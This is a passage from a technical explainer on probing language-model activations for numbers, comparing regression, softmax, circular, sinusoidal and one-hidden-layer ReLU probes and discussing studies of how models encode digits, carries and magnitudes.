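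The combined answer can still be right, but by a small margin. Fitting the ten classifiers without a penalty to equally common, noise-free digits gives each digit the highest probability at its own position. At position 4, the classifier for 4 outputs 10.2%, while those for 3 and 5 both output 9.6%. If the training set contains 10% fewer 4s than other digits, the classifier for 4 falls to about 9.2% there and the probe never predicts 4. Joint training on the same data avoids this because the scores kt − k²/2 separate the digits regardless of how common each one is.

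*Decision Boundaries of Multinomial and One-vs-Rest Logistic Regression*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows the effect with noisy data. It fits both kinds of classifier to 1,000 points in three clusters that lie roughly in a row. Joint training misclassifies 5 of these points, and one-vs-rest misclassifies 24. The two methods draw similar boundaries for the outer clusters but clearly different ones for the middle cluster.

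One-vs-rest works much better when the digits are evenly spaced around a circle, because a single linear cut can then separate each digit from the rest. The digit 7 projects to 1 along its own direction, while its neighbours 6 and 8 project to 0.81, so a threshold of 0.9 isolates it. A poor one-vs-rest result may therefore only mean that the values lie along a line, and a joint softmax probe is a better test of whether they are readable at all.

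### Convex regions

Joint training does not remove every geometric limit. The probe answers k wherever

(wₖ − wⱼ) · x + bₖ − bⱼ > 0 for every other value j

Each of these conditions restricts the activations to one side of a flat boundary. As Grivas and colleagues point out, the region for k is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex. If the probe predicts 7 for two activations, it also predicts 7 for every activation on the straight line between them.

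Units digits in a pure magnitude code break this rule. If the network stores each number n at position n along a line, then 7 and 17 both have the units digit 7, and a probe that gets both right must also answer 7 for 12. Over the numbers 0 to 99, each digit gets at most one interval of the line, and an interval must cover at least 11 numbers to contain its digit twice. A probe can therefore be right for at most 19 of the 100 numbers, which it achieves by answering 0 for 0 to 10, 1 for 11 to 21, and so on up to 8 for 88 to 98 and 9 for 99. For the numbers 0 to 999, the limit is 109 out of 1,000, barely better than guessing.

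The hundreds digit is easy to read from the same code, because each digit covers one unbroken stretch of a hundred numbers. A softmax probe with a separate score for each of the 1,000 numbers could also read the code, and a researcher could then look up the units digit. So the limit depends on both the layout and the labels, and a probe can fail even when the activations contain the information. The limit also means that if a softmax probe reads units digits accurately on held-out numbers from a wide range, the activations must contain more than magnitude along a straight line.

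### Three or seven

The two losses lead to different predictions when an activation is ambiguous. If it is equally compatible with 3 and 7, a regression probe predicts their average, 5, which is never correct. A softmax probe minimizes the expected cross-entropy, −½ log p₃ − ½ log p₇, by assigning each digit a probability of one half, so whichever of the two it picks is correct half the time.

The probabilities also give the regression's answer as their weighted average, 3p₃ + 7p₇ = 5. A reading of 5 alone could reflect either a high probability of 5 or an even split between 3 and 7. In the earlier tens-digit example, where regression was always wrong, a softmax probe that assigned 55% to 9 and 45% to 0 would be right 55% of the time.

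Linear scores cannot always produce the probabilities that minimise the loss, though. With the rounding scores kt − k²/2, the score of 5 is always 2 higher than the average of the scores of 3 and 7, whatever t is, so 3 and 7 can never both score higher than 5. The probe can divide its probability between 3 and 7 only if the activation represents the evidence for each along a different direction.

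*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that models trained on squared error failed abruptly when a target's distribution changed from one peak to two. Bishop's mixture density networks, which predict several weighted normal distributions, could recover both peaks but often failed to converge, even on simple data with one peak. When the target has a short, fixed list of possible values, a softmax probe avoids this convergence problem because its loss is convex.

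### Order, examples and unseen values

When a probe treats numbers as separate labels, its cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on how far the wrong values are from the correct one. If 7 is correct and the probe gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to 8 or to 0, although the mean of the predicted distribution is 7.4 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. The probe therefore has to learn from examples alone that neighbouring values tend to have similar activations.

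A softmax probe also needs many more parameters than a regression probe. For activations with 4,096 entries, a regression probe has 4,097 parameters, a softmax probe for ten digits has 40,970, and one for the whole numbers from 0 to 999 has about 4.1 million. The softmax probe needs training examples of each value, and the 560 training additions used by Sun and colleagues could not have covered every possible three-digit sum.

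The probe can't learn to predict values that have no training examples, because every training step lowers their scores on the current activation. Using a separate probe for each digit avoids much of this problem. Three probes with ten scores each cover a thousand numbers, provided that the activations encode numbers in a way that lets a linear probe read single digits.

Given enough examples, a probe that treats values as unordered classes can still recover their order. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear readouts with one score per class on frozen activations of models that process images and text, using ordered labels such as ratings. When the prompt described the rating scale, the rank correlation between predicted and true labels ranged from 0.756 to 0.938 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

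Ordinal losses build the order in. The classical version, the ordered logit model, uses one score for all values and cuts it at increasing thresholds θₖ:

P(y ≤ k | x) = σ(θₖ − w · x)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies this model to graded human preferences. For ten digits, the model needs only one weight vector and nine thresholds. A related method, in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019), turns each label into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the value is above 0, above 1, and so on. When the digits lie on a line, a single cut can answer each question. The number of yes answers gives the digit if the answers are consistent, which the method is designed to guarantee.

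A milder remedy keeps the softmax and adds a cost for distance. The number token loss, which Zausinger and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Regress, Don't Guess* for training language models, adds

α Σᵥ p(v) |v − y|

where y is the correct digit, the sum runs over all ten digits v, and α sets the strength. In the example above, the misplaced 0.4 adds 0.4α if it goes to 8 and 2.8α if it goes to 0. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict households' economic behaviour, found that fine-tuning with this loss predicted numbers and probabilities better than fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone, for about 1% more computation.

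Whether such losses suit a probe depends on how the network arranges the digits. On a circle, 9 and 0 are neighbours, but the added term gives the largest penalty for confusing them. The ordered logit model has a more serious problem with a circle: it reads only one direction, so it can't recover the circle any better than a regression can. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) dropped the distance term from its loss for a similar reason. When it plotted a language model's activations for the ten digits in two dimensions, the numerical order was weak, and 0 lay close to 8 rather than to 1. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but the concern is still valid, because a probe with a built-in order partly tests whether the activations follow that order.

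### Comparing two numbers

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compares regression and logistic probes most directly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner generated 11,200 questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", each with one number in scientific notation, and used 8,000 of them for training. Their regression probes had a very high R², but the readings were too noisy to rank numbers close together.

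Yuchi and colleagues also trained a binary logistic probe to predict which of two numbers was larger. Its accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 93.5% to 98.9% across the seven models. When they put the questions to the same models, with one solved example, the models answered between 50% and 70% correctly.

The choice of loss explains only part of the logistic probe's advantage over regression, because the two probes read different tokens. The regressions read each number at its own last token, and at the first number the model has not yet processed the second. The logistic probe read the end of the prompt, where the model may already have compared them. To separate the effects of loss and position, a third probe used regression at the end of the prompt to predict log₂(a/b), the logarithm of the ratio of the two numbers. In all seven models it did better than comparing two separate readings,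 and in three it did about as well as the logistic probe. In those three, position seems to account for most of the advantage. In the other four, the logistic probe did much better on close pairs, which suggests that the activation encodes the outcome of the comparison more precisely than the size of the difference.

*Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (Ge, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison at a single position. Its model works in chunks, erases each chunk of text when it is finished, and carries information forward only in four vectors called registers. After the model was trained on long additions and subtractions, a linear probe predicted the final answer from the registers with a correlation of 0.85, and another predicted its sign with 94.1% accuracy. If true and predicted answers followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero,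 the sign of the numeric prediction would be right in ½ + arcsin(0.85)/π of cases, or 82%, well below the sign probe's accuracy. The normal assumption is rough, but the result fits the four models in which a direct classifier beat regression. A probe trained to predict a number's category can succeed where a numeric estimate is too noisy.

The gap between the probes and the models' own answers is less striking than it looks, because the probes had 8,000 training questions while the models had one example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which was also the correct choice in that example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, Llama-2-7B switched to the first. More examples improved all the models' scores.

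Ordinary fine-tuning on the training questions closed most of the gap, raising average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. When Yuchi and colleagues added the logistic probe's loss during fine-tuning, with a weight of 0.02, the average rose to 94.8%. Mistral-7B improved from 95.7% to 99.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 96.4% to 95.8%. Adding a regression probe's loss did not help. Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that better internal representations produce better answers. This is plausible, but the probe's label is also the answer the model has to write, so the added loss may have helped simply by giving the model more training on the same question.

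These results come from synthetic questions with fixed wording. The researchers tried only regression on numbers in scientific papers, and it fitted much less well. They suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may lie along different directions, which no single linear probe could capture.

### Carries and digits in addition

Softmax probes have given conflicting results about when the digits of a sum become readable. Yan (2025) reports the most positive results in *Addition in Four Movements*. Yan trained softmax probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the activation just before the model writes its answer.

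One set of probes was tested on identifying the exact sum within a group of ten consecutive values, such as 500 to 509, with 400 examples of each. Accuracy was near chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16, and was close to 100% from layer 19. Binary probes for carries improved similarly, with accuracy rising gradually at layer 14 and reaching nearly 100% at layer 19 for all three columns. Probes for the individual digits of three-digit sums improved more slowly and levelled off at high accuracy only after layer 28. According to the published abstract, peak accuracy was typically 95% and at most 99%.

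Yan concludes that the model first works out carries and sums and later represents the separate digits. The probes' training data could also explain this delay, even if the model computed everything at layer 19. Within the group 500 to 509, naming the sum is the same task as naming its units digit, so the units digit was already readable at layer 19 when the other digits were fixed. The later digit probes had a harder task, because they needed directions that work for every hundreds and tens digit, and they had fewer examples, with 1,000 problems in total against 4,000 for each group of sums.

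Overlap between the training and test sets may also have inflated the sum probes' accuracy. Only 501 ordered pairs of non-negative integers add up to 500, so a set of 400 such problems must contain many exact repeats or pairs that appear in both orders. A random split puts many of these matching problems in different sets, one in training and the other in test.

Yan also tested the hundreds-digit probe, which was trained on additions, on subtractions and multiplications. Its accuracy was far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the three operations seem to share part of their code for the hundreds digit. The size of the shared part is unclear, because Yan reports an accuracy of 60% to 70% for subtraction in one place and almost 90% in another.

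*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, November 2026) found much less. It probed two training stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on additions of two, four and six digits. Binary logistic probes predicted carries and softmax probes predicted result digits, with a separate probe for each column. The accuracies below are for the end of the prompt, averaged over layers.

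| Target | Earlier stage | Final stage | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 71.1% | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Carry out of a column | 72.2% | 72.7% | 54.8% |
| Result digit | 22.8% | 22.7% | 25.2% |

The probes could read the carries, though far from perfectly. They could not reliably read the result digit, either here or two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, where accuracy was about 20%. The digit probes did beat the 10% expected from random guessing. Dalton weighted all digits equally during training, so the probes were not rewarded for favouring common ones, which makes the last column a harsh standard for them.

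The shortage of examples probably hurt the digit probes most. The number of training problems fell from 192 at the earlier stage to 125 at the final stage because Dalton discarded responses that ran past the length limit. A carry probe for the units column had roughly a hundred examples of each label, while a digit probe had fewer than twenty. Only the six-digit problems have operand digits in the fifth and sixth columns, and the final stage had just 17 of those for training, an average of fewer than two per digit.

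Dalton's probe position also differs from Yan's. Dalton's prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so at the end of the prompt the model was about to write an explanation and may not have computed the answer yet. The low digit accuracy could be because the model had not computed the answer, because the activations are arranged in a way that linear scores can't separate, or because there was too little data. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

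Dalton also tested whether the model used the carry that the probes had found. He shifted activations along the probe's direction until they looked like those of problems with the opposite carry. This made the answer with the opposite carry no more likely than equally large shifts in random directions did. The model may still use the carry, because a probe with 70% accuracy gives only a rough estimate of the direction, and a model could spread a carry over several tokens and layers.

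## Linear readouts with cosine and sine targets

When a network stores a digit as a point on one circle, the point's two coordinates are linear functions of the activation, but the digit isn't. Linear regression with rounding fails because it tries to predict the digit directly. A circular probe predicts the coordinates and calculates the digit from them, so it can read a periodic code without a hidden layer.

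### From two regressions to an angle

For a digit t, the probe fits two linear functions of the activation x by least squares:

ĉ = w₁ · x + b₁, with the target cos(2πt/10)

ŝ = w₂ · x + b₂, with the target sin(2πt/10)

It then converts the angle of the point (ĉ, ŝ) into a digit:

t̂ = round(10 · atan2(ŝ, ĉ) / 2π)

The function atan2 gives a point's angle around the origin, here between 0 and 2π. If the cosine and sine outputs are −0.25 and −0.80, the angle is about 253°. Each digit takes up 36°, so the reading is 7.02, which rounds to 7. A rounded result of 10 counts as 0. Calculating the angle is a nonlinear step, but it has no learned parameters. The probe has a fifth as many parameters as a softmax probe for ten digits.

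The point (−0.25, −0.80) is closer to the centre than the true position of 7, (−0.31, −0.95), but this doesn't affect the decoded digit, which depends only on the angle. Noise and a ridge penalty both pull a regression's outputs towards the average target. If all digits are equally common, that average is 4.5 for a probe that predicts the digit directly, so the pull distorts the readings of 0 and 9 most. With cosine and sine targets, the average is the centre of the circle, and shrinking both coordinates by the same factor leaves the angle unchanged.

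A reading is correct if the angle is off by less than 18°, so the nearest boundary is sin 18° = 0.31 from the digit's position. If each coordinate in the activation has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the R² for each coordinate is 0.5/(0.5 + s²), and the probability of a correct reading is about 2Φ(0.31/s) − 1. An R² of 0.90 therefore gives 81% accuracy, and 0.95 gives 94%. A regression probe with an R² of 0.90 is correct about 42% of the time.

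This margin shrinks as the number of positions on the circle grows. With 2,000 numbers on one circle, it is sin 0.09° = 0.0016, so the coordinates must be about 200 times as precise as for ten digits.

### Sine waves as class weights

Unlike an ordinary softmax probe, a sinusoidal probe can name numbers missing from its training data, because it ties the weight vectors together with a formula. The score of the number n is

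sₙ = Σⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼn + φⱼ) (uⱼ · x)

where each uⱼ is a learned direction in activation space, and aⱼ, fⱼ and φⱼ are the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave that belongs to it. The weight vector for n is therefore Σⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼn + φⱼ) uⱼ. The formula supplies one for every n, whether or not n occurred in training.

Suppose that the activation holds a number m as a point on a circle with period T, and that two of the directions pick out its coordinates. With one cosine wave and one sine wave, the score of n becomes

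cos(2πn/T) cos(2πm/T) + sin(2πn/T) sin(2πm/T) = cos(2π(n − m)/T)

This score is highest when n equals m or differs from m by a whole number of periods. For the digits 0 to 9 and T = 10, the highest-scoring digit is the one the angle calculation would give. To tell more numbers apart, the probe adds the scores from several periods. The table shows the scores for an activation that encodes 27 on four circles of equal size.

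| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 26 or 28 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 25 or 29 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 22 or 32 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 17 or 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The circle with period 100 can identify any number from 0 to 99, but it separates 27 from 28 by only 0.002. Adding the short periods widens that gap to 2.88. The short periods don't separate 27 from 17 or 37, so those become the numbers most easily confused with it.

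The open model GPT-J makes addition errors that fit this pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. They checked whether missed carries could explain the answers that were 10 too low and found no evidence that they did.

### Digits of numbers up to 2,000

Levy and Geva used the angle method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models each number as plain text and fitted a separate circular probe for every digit position at every layer. They also wrote the numbers in other bases from 2 to 14 and trained probes for those digits. They counted a reading as correct only if every digit was right.

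On the 200 held-out numbers, the base-10 probes had an average accuracy of 91% in Llama and 92% in Mistral. If errors in the four digit positions were independent, accuracy per digit would be about 98%. At Mistral's best layer, the probes read all 200 numbers correctly. Probes for most other bases stayed below 20%, though those for base 5 did noticeably better.

The smallest bases were at a disadvantage because they need more digits. A number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, so 86% accuracy on each digit would leave only about 20% of numbers entirely right. But bases 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 need four digits for this range, like base 10, so their low scores are good evidence that the activations encode decimal digits in particular.

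Accuracy was under 1% when the probe predicted the whole number as a single angle. The probe would fail even if the network represented the number's rough size as an angle, because distinguishing 2,000 positions on a circle requires very precise coordinates.

The digit probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in their training data. For the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, accuracy peaked at layer 14, at 68.6% (35 of 51 words).

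To test whether the model uses these directions, Levy and Geva tried to change one digit at a time. Moving a digit's point half a turn around the circle adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry, so doing this to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They made this change at layer 3 in prompts such as "375+0=" for every number from 0 to 999, and checked whether the model wrote the altered number.

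| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time. "Close" seems to mean within 100 of the right number for the hundreds digit, within 10 for the tens and within 1 for the units. By that definition, a random number would be close about 19% of the time for the hundreds digit, 2% for the tens and 0.3% for the units, so the units result is the most impressive of the three.

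The intervention required a large scaling factor, and Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model represents the number in several forms at once and that a larger component outweighs the others. Some of the information may also have left the number's position before layer 3.

### Embeddings of unseen numbers

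Kadlčík and colleagues used the second method, with sine waves in the class weights, on the input embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999. Each integer has one embedding, so a probe can't be trained on one example of 42 and tested on another. They divided the integers into 20 groups and tested on each group in turn. The probe's possible answers included only the training numbers during training, but all 1,000 integers during testing.

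The sinusoidal probe learned how to combine fixed sine and cosine waves, using 100 directions of the embedding. It was compared with the two regressions and with a probe of the same design that used the binary digits of n instead of waves. The binary probe also shares weights between numbers, because it uses a formula to give every number a weight vector. The wave version consistently beat it, so sharing weights can't be the whole reason for the near-perfect accuracy.

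Kadlčík and colleagues ran two controls to check that the probe wasn't producing the result by itself. In one, they replaced the embeddings with random normal vectors. In the other, they shuffled which embedding belonged to which number. Accuracy was zero in both cases.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting their embeddings until the probe read them correctly reduced the model's errors in additions involving these numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and in multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This suggests the model uses the wave pattern, although four numbers are a very small sample.

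The model's ordinary errors give mixed support. Operands in the addition test ran from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could appear as an operand. It appears in about 0.4% of the problems but in 4.6% of the model's errors. In subtraction, misread numbers appear in about 0.6% of problems, by a similar calculation, and in 0.4% of the errors.

OLMo 2 32B, the one model whose numbers the probe didn't read almost perfectly, got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model may therefore score low on this probe and still represent numbers precisely, perhaps in a form that the sine and cosine waves don't fit.

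### Numbers in running text

Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to activations inside the models. Their probe learns each wave's frequency, phase and amplitude, and assigns exactly one wave to each learned direction. They tested it on six models from three families, using numbers in recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematical word problems. They again held out some numbers entirely.

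This probe and the older one with fixed waves were more than 80% accurate at nearly every layer, and usually more than 90%. Accuracy was lowest at the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most of the others. In all six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the held-out layer if it was an intermediate layer. The models therefore seem to represent numbers in almost the same way across most layers.

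The type of training text mattered more than the layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts read other synthetic prompts well but failed on natural text. Probes trained on natural text worked on both. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that findings from purely synthetic prompts may not hold in ordinary use. The failure of the synthetic-prompt probes on natural text supports this well. The success of the natural-text probes on synthetic prompts is less surprising, because mathematical datasets supplied about 84% of the study's natural-language contexts, so these probes were probably trained on plenty of arithmetic.

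The researchers also trained probes to predict the correct result of an arithmetic problem, with accuracy above 80% for multiplication. In Llama 3.2 3B, probes could read the correct answer from at least one layer in 26.3% of the multiplications and 56.8% of the subtractions that the model got wrong. Counting a success at any layer gives the probes many chances to be right.

For a causal test, they steered the model towards the right answer. For each possible result y they searched for a vector e that the probe reads as y, and then replaced the activation h with the mixture

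αh + (1 − α)e

whenever the model was about to answer wrongly. At the best layers this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The experimenter has to know the correct answer in advance, so the method can't repair a calculator. The figures also use the value of α that worked best in each setting, which makes them somewhat optimistic. Still, vectors built only from the probe changed many answers to the intended number, whereas the regression direction of Zhu and colleagues could only make answers larger or smaller.

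### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the activation from the number. To find periods, they applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the integers from 0 to 360, and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 because its component was large and it suits a decimal system. A straight line also fitted the main direction of variation among the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99.

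The resulting helix has nine terms: the number a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods, although the sine with period 2 is zero for every integer. After PCA reduces the activations to their top 100 principal components, least squares fits a matrix that maps the nine terms to the reduced activations. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a straight line explains 61% of the variance of the sine with period 100, the longest of the four, so the fit can't cleanly separate the number's size from its position on that circle.

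Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first operand, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer to a + b. For comparison, they inserted the real activation for a, its nine main directions of variation, the circles without the line, and a degree-nine polynomial in a. The table gives the rise at the best layer for five tasks.

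| Inserted at the operand | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 | x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| Nine main directions | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, while the polynomial, which has as many terms, had 37%. Removing the helix directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. On the last three tasks, the nine main directions did better than the helix, so GPT-J's number activations probably contain further structure that matters outside addition and subtraction.

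The fit generalized to new numbers. When the researchers used 80% of the numbers for fitting and the other 20% for patching, the helix outperformed the main directions of variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. In another test, the researchers fitted a helix with period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3. The numbers that do end in 3 then fell roughly in their correct places, with 93 between 89 and 95.

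At the equals sign, a helix in the sum a + b also fitted the activations well, at some layers better than the top 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotating the operands' circles, like the hand of a clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. The fit at the equals sign was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

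They also asked why a model would use circles when a line seems simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The low accuracy is expected from that R², because each reading has a typical error of about 1.6 and the sum of two has an error of about 2.2, so rounding would give the right answer in about 18% of cases.

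### Whether the probe supplies the pattern

Training a probe to predict sines and cosines assumes that the model encodes numbers as sinusoids. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since their method requires prior knowledge of how a model arranges numbers. The concern is that a flexible enough probe would find sinusoidal structure in any activations.

The probe fails on random vectors, shuffled embeddings and OLMo 2 32B, which is good evidence that its success elsewhere isn't just overfitting. It can fit waves to the training numbers in all of these cases, but the fitted waves predict the held-out numbers only if the embeddings follow the pattern.

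Such tests are also stronger evidence than a visible periodic pattern. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of all of them. A softmax probe read the remainder modulo 10 well from a transformer but did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger. Counts of how often each number occurs in the text also have these peaks.

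The peak measures only how far apart the averages of the ten groups of numbers are. If the embeddings within each group vary widely in the same directions, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Adding residual connections to the LSTM reduced this problem, and the probe's accuracy rose well above chance.

Researchers can also search all periods instead of choosing them in advance. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted sine and cosine probes for every period from 1 to 150 to sums Llama-3.1-8B was calculating. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. Longer periods also fitted well, but without sharp peaks, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit base 10.

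They then applied the same probes to questions such as "What is four months after March?", which were not in the training data. The model first added the numbers in base 10, which gives 7 in this example, and then converted the sum into a month. Changing the probes' angles so that they read 6 should make the model answer June instead of July, and on average such changes moved the answers to the intended month. Results varied considerably between prompts, and the change had to be ten times the natural size. The probes' control over answers about months would be hard to explain if they had only imposed a pattern on the addition data.

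These replies work less well for circular probes that read one digit at a time. Suppose a network gave each of the ten digits its own direction, all perpendicular to one another, with no circle. Two regressions could still predict the cosine and sine perfectly by assigning each direction its digit's coordinates. Testing on held-out numbers would not expose this, because every digit appears in the training data.

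Levy and Geva's digit-flipping experiment doesn't rule out this layout either. Reversing the probe's two components at normal strength would leave the original digit with a value of 0.6 and give the digit five steps away 0.4. With the factor of 19, the values become −3 and 4, so the model would write the intended digit even though its digits don't lie on a circle. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence for a separate code for each decimal digit, but weaker evidence that the code is a circle. In their plot of Llama 3 8B's activations, the numbers from 0 to 999 form only half a circle.

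A stricter test trains the probe on all but one position of the circle and tests it on the one left out. Štefánik and colleagues did this for the days of the week and the months, and their probe identified 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months in every model. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the probe could not have placed the missing one. It was less accurate on the words "one" to "ten", getting roughly five to eight correct.

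All the probe's errors on days and months were on the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the probe failed instead on Sunday and December, which now came first, so the errors come from the probe rather than from how the models represent Monday or January. The researchers suspect the cause is the label 0, which the first item always has. In the formula for the scores, fⱼn + φⱼ reduces to φⱼ when n is 0, so the frequencies learned from the other items no longer affect the score.

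## The one-hidden-layer ReLU probe

An MLP probe's hidden ReLU units learn nonlinear functions during training, so the probe can read arrangements that no linear readout can. The researcher doesn't have to guess how the activations encode the quantity, as they do when choosing sine and cosine targets. But a correct answer is weaker evidence about the network than one from a linear probe, because the MLP probe may have done part of the calculation itself.

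### How ReLU units bend a line

Write h = ReLU(W₁ᵀx + b₁) for the outputs of the m hidden units. The version with one score per value is a softmax probe applied to h instead of x. The version with a numeric output is a regression probe applied to h:

ŷ = round(v · h + c)

where v holds m weights and c is a constant. The two versions usually keep the losses of those probes, so the numeric one still averages between candidate values and the other still divides its probability among them.

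The number of hidden units varies widely. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses 50, while Sun and colleagues use 512. For activations with 4,096 entries, a probe with 512 hidden units and ten output scores has about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 51 times as many as a softmax probe. The MLP probe's loss is not convex, so two training runs on the same data can produce different probes.

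Each hidden unit computes a linear function of the activation and replaces negative results with zero. Along a straight line in activation space, its output is therefore zero on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. A weighted sum of m units consists of straight pieces and can bend at most m times. Two units are enough to make a step. If t is the position along the line, then

ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10)

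is 0 up to t = 9, rises to 1 at t = 10, and stays at 1 because the two slopes cancel.

### Nineteen units that read the units digit

Suppose that an activation holds a number n from 0 to 99 only as its position along one direction, so that a suitable weight vector w gives t = w · x = n. No softmax probe can read the units digit from this code for more than 19% of the numbers, because its regions are convex. An MLP probe can get all of them right by subtracting 10 whenever t reaches a multiple of 10:

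u = ReLU(t) − 10 Σₖ [ReLU(t − 10k + 1) − ReLU(t − 10k)], with k running from 1 to 9

The probe uses nineteen hidden units, one for the value and two for each of the nine thresholds. The units share the weight vector w and differ only in their constants, which are 0, −9, −10, −19, −20 and so on down to −90.

| n | First unit | Steps completed | Reading u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 37 | 37 | 3 | 7 |
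| 39 | 39 | 3 | 9 |
| 40 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 9 | 8 |

The same hidden units work for a probe with one score per digit, because the rounding scores ku − k²/2 are linear functions of them.

A probe with a numeric output needs at least eighteen hidden units, because each unit can add only one bend and the output must bend eighteen times: downwards near 9, 19, ..., 89 and upwards near 10, 20, ..., 90. For the numbers 0 to 999, the same construction takes 199 units, well below the 512 that Sun and colleagues used. However, the construction only proves that suitable weights exist. Training must still find them, placing every bend in the correct narrow gap between two integers.

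### How exact the magnitude must be

Small errors in t can make the construction above give the wrong digit. Its reading falls from 9 to 0 between t = 39 and t = 40, so at t = 39.1 it is 8.1, which rounds to 8 instead of 9. Moving the two bends to 39.49 and 39.51 and raising their output weights from 10 to 500 fixes this. With the same change at every threshold, the probe tolerates errors of up to 0.49 in t.

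A probe that reads the units digit from magnitude alone can't do much better than rounding to the nearest whole number. If the activation for 37 lies at 37.6, it looks more like a slightly misplaced 38. With normally distributed errors, the probe therefore gets the units digit right about as often as rounding gives the exact number. For numbers from 0 to 99, that is 14% of the time at an R² of 0.99 and 92% at 0.9999.

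An R² of 0.99 can leave the units digit almost at chance. Researchers have measured magnitude codes that are too coarse to recover this digit reliably. Kantamneni and Tegmark's linear fit to GPT-J's activations has an R² of 0.997, which would give the correct units digit about 25% of the time. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Mistral-7B's median error is 2.3%, which is more than half a unit for any number above about 22. An MLP probe that read units digits from such activations with 90% accuracy would have to use another code, such as a circle for each digit.

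This argument applies only if the errors are noise. If the activations encoded the numbers 1 to 99 on an exact logarithmic scale, a linear regression on n would have an R² of only 0.80 because the relationship is curved. Every number would still have its own position, so an MLP probe could straighten the curve and read the digit. Before ruling out magnitude as the source of the digit, a researcher should fit a smooth curve and measure the scatter around it. That scatter can then be compared with half the distance between neighbouring numbers, which is only 0.007 near 99 on a base-2 logarithmic scale.

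### When the MLP probe does better

If an MLP probe beats a well-trained linear readout on held-out data, the activation contains information about the target that the linear readout misses. The network may have stored the number in a curved or folded arrangement. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a likely case in TabICLv2, a model that predicts missing values in tables. Ridge regression on its activations had an R² of at most 0.07 at every layer, but the model's own predictions had an R² of 0.805. A nonlinear output stage computes those predictions from the last layer, so that layer must contain the information. The ridge probe's R² there was −0.47, worse than always predicting the average, so overfitting probably contributed to its failure.

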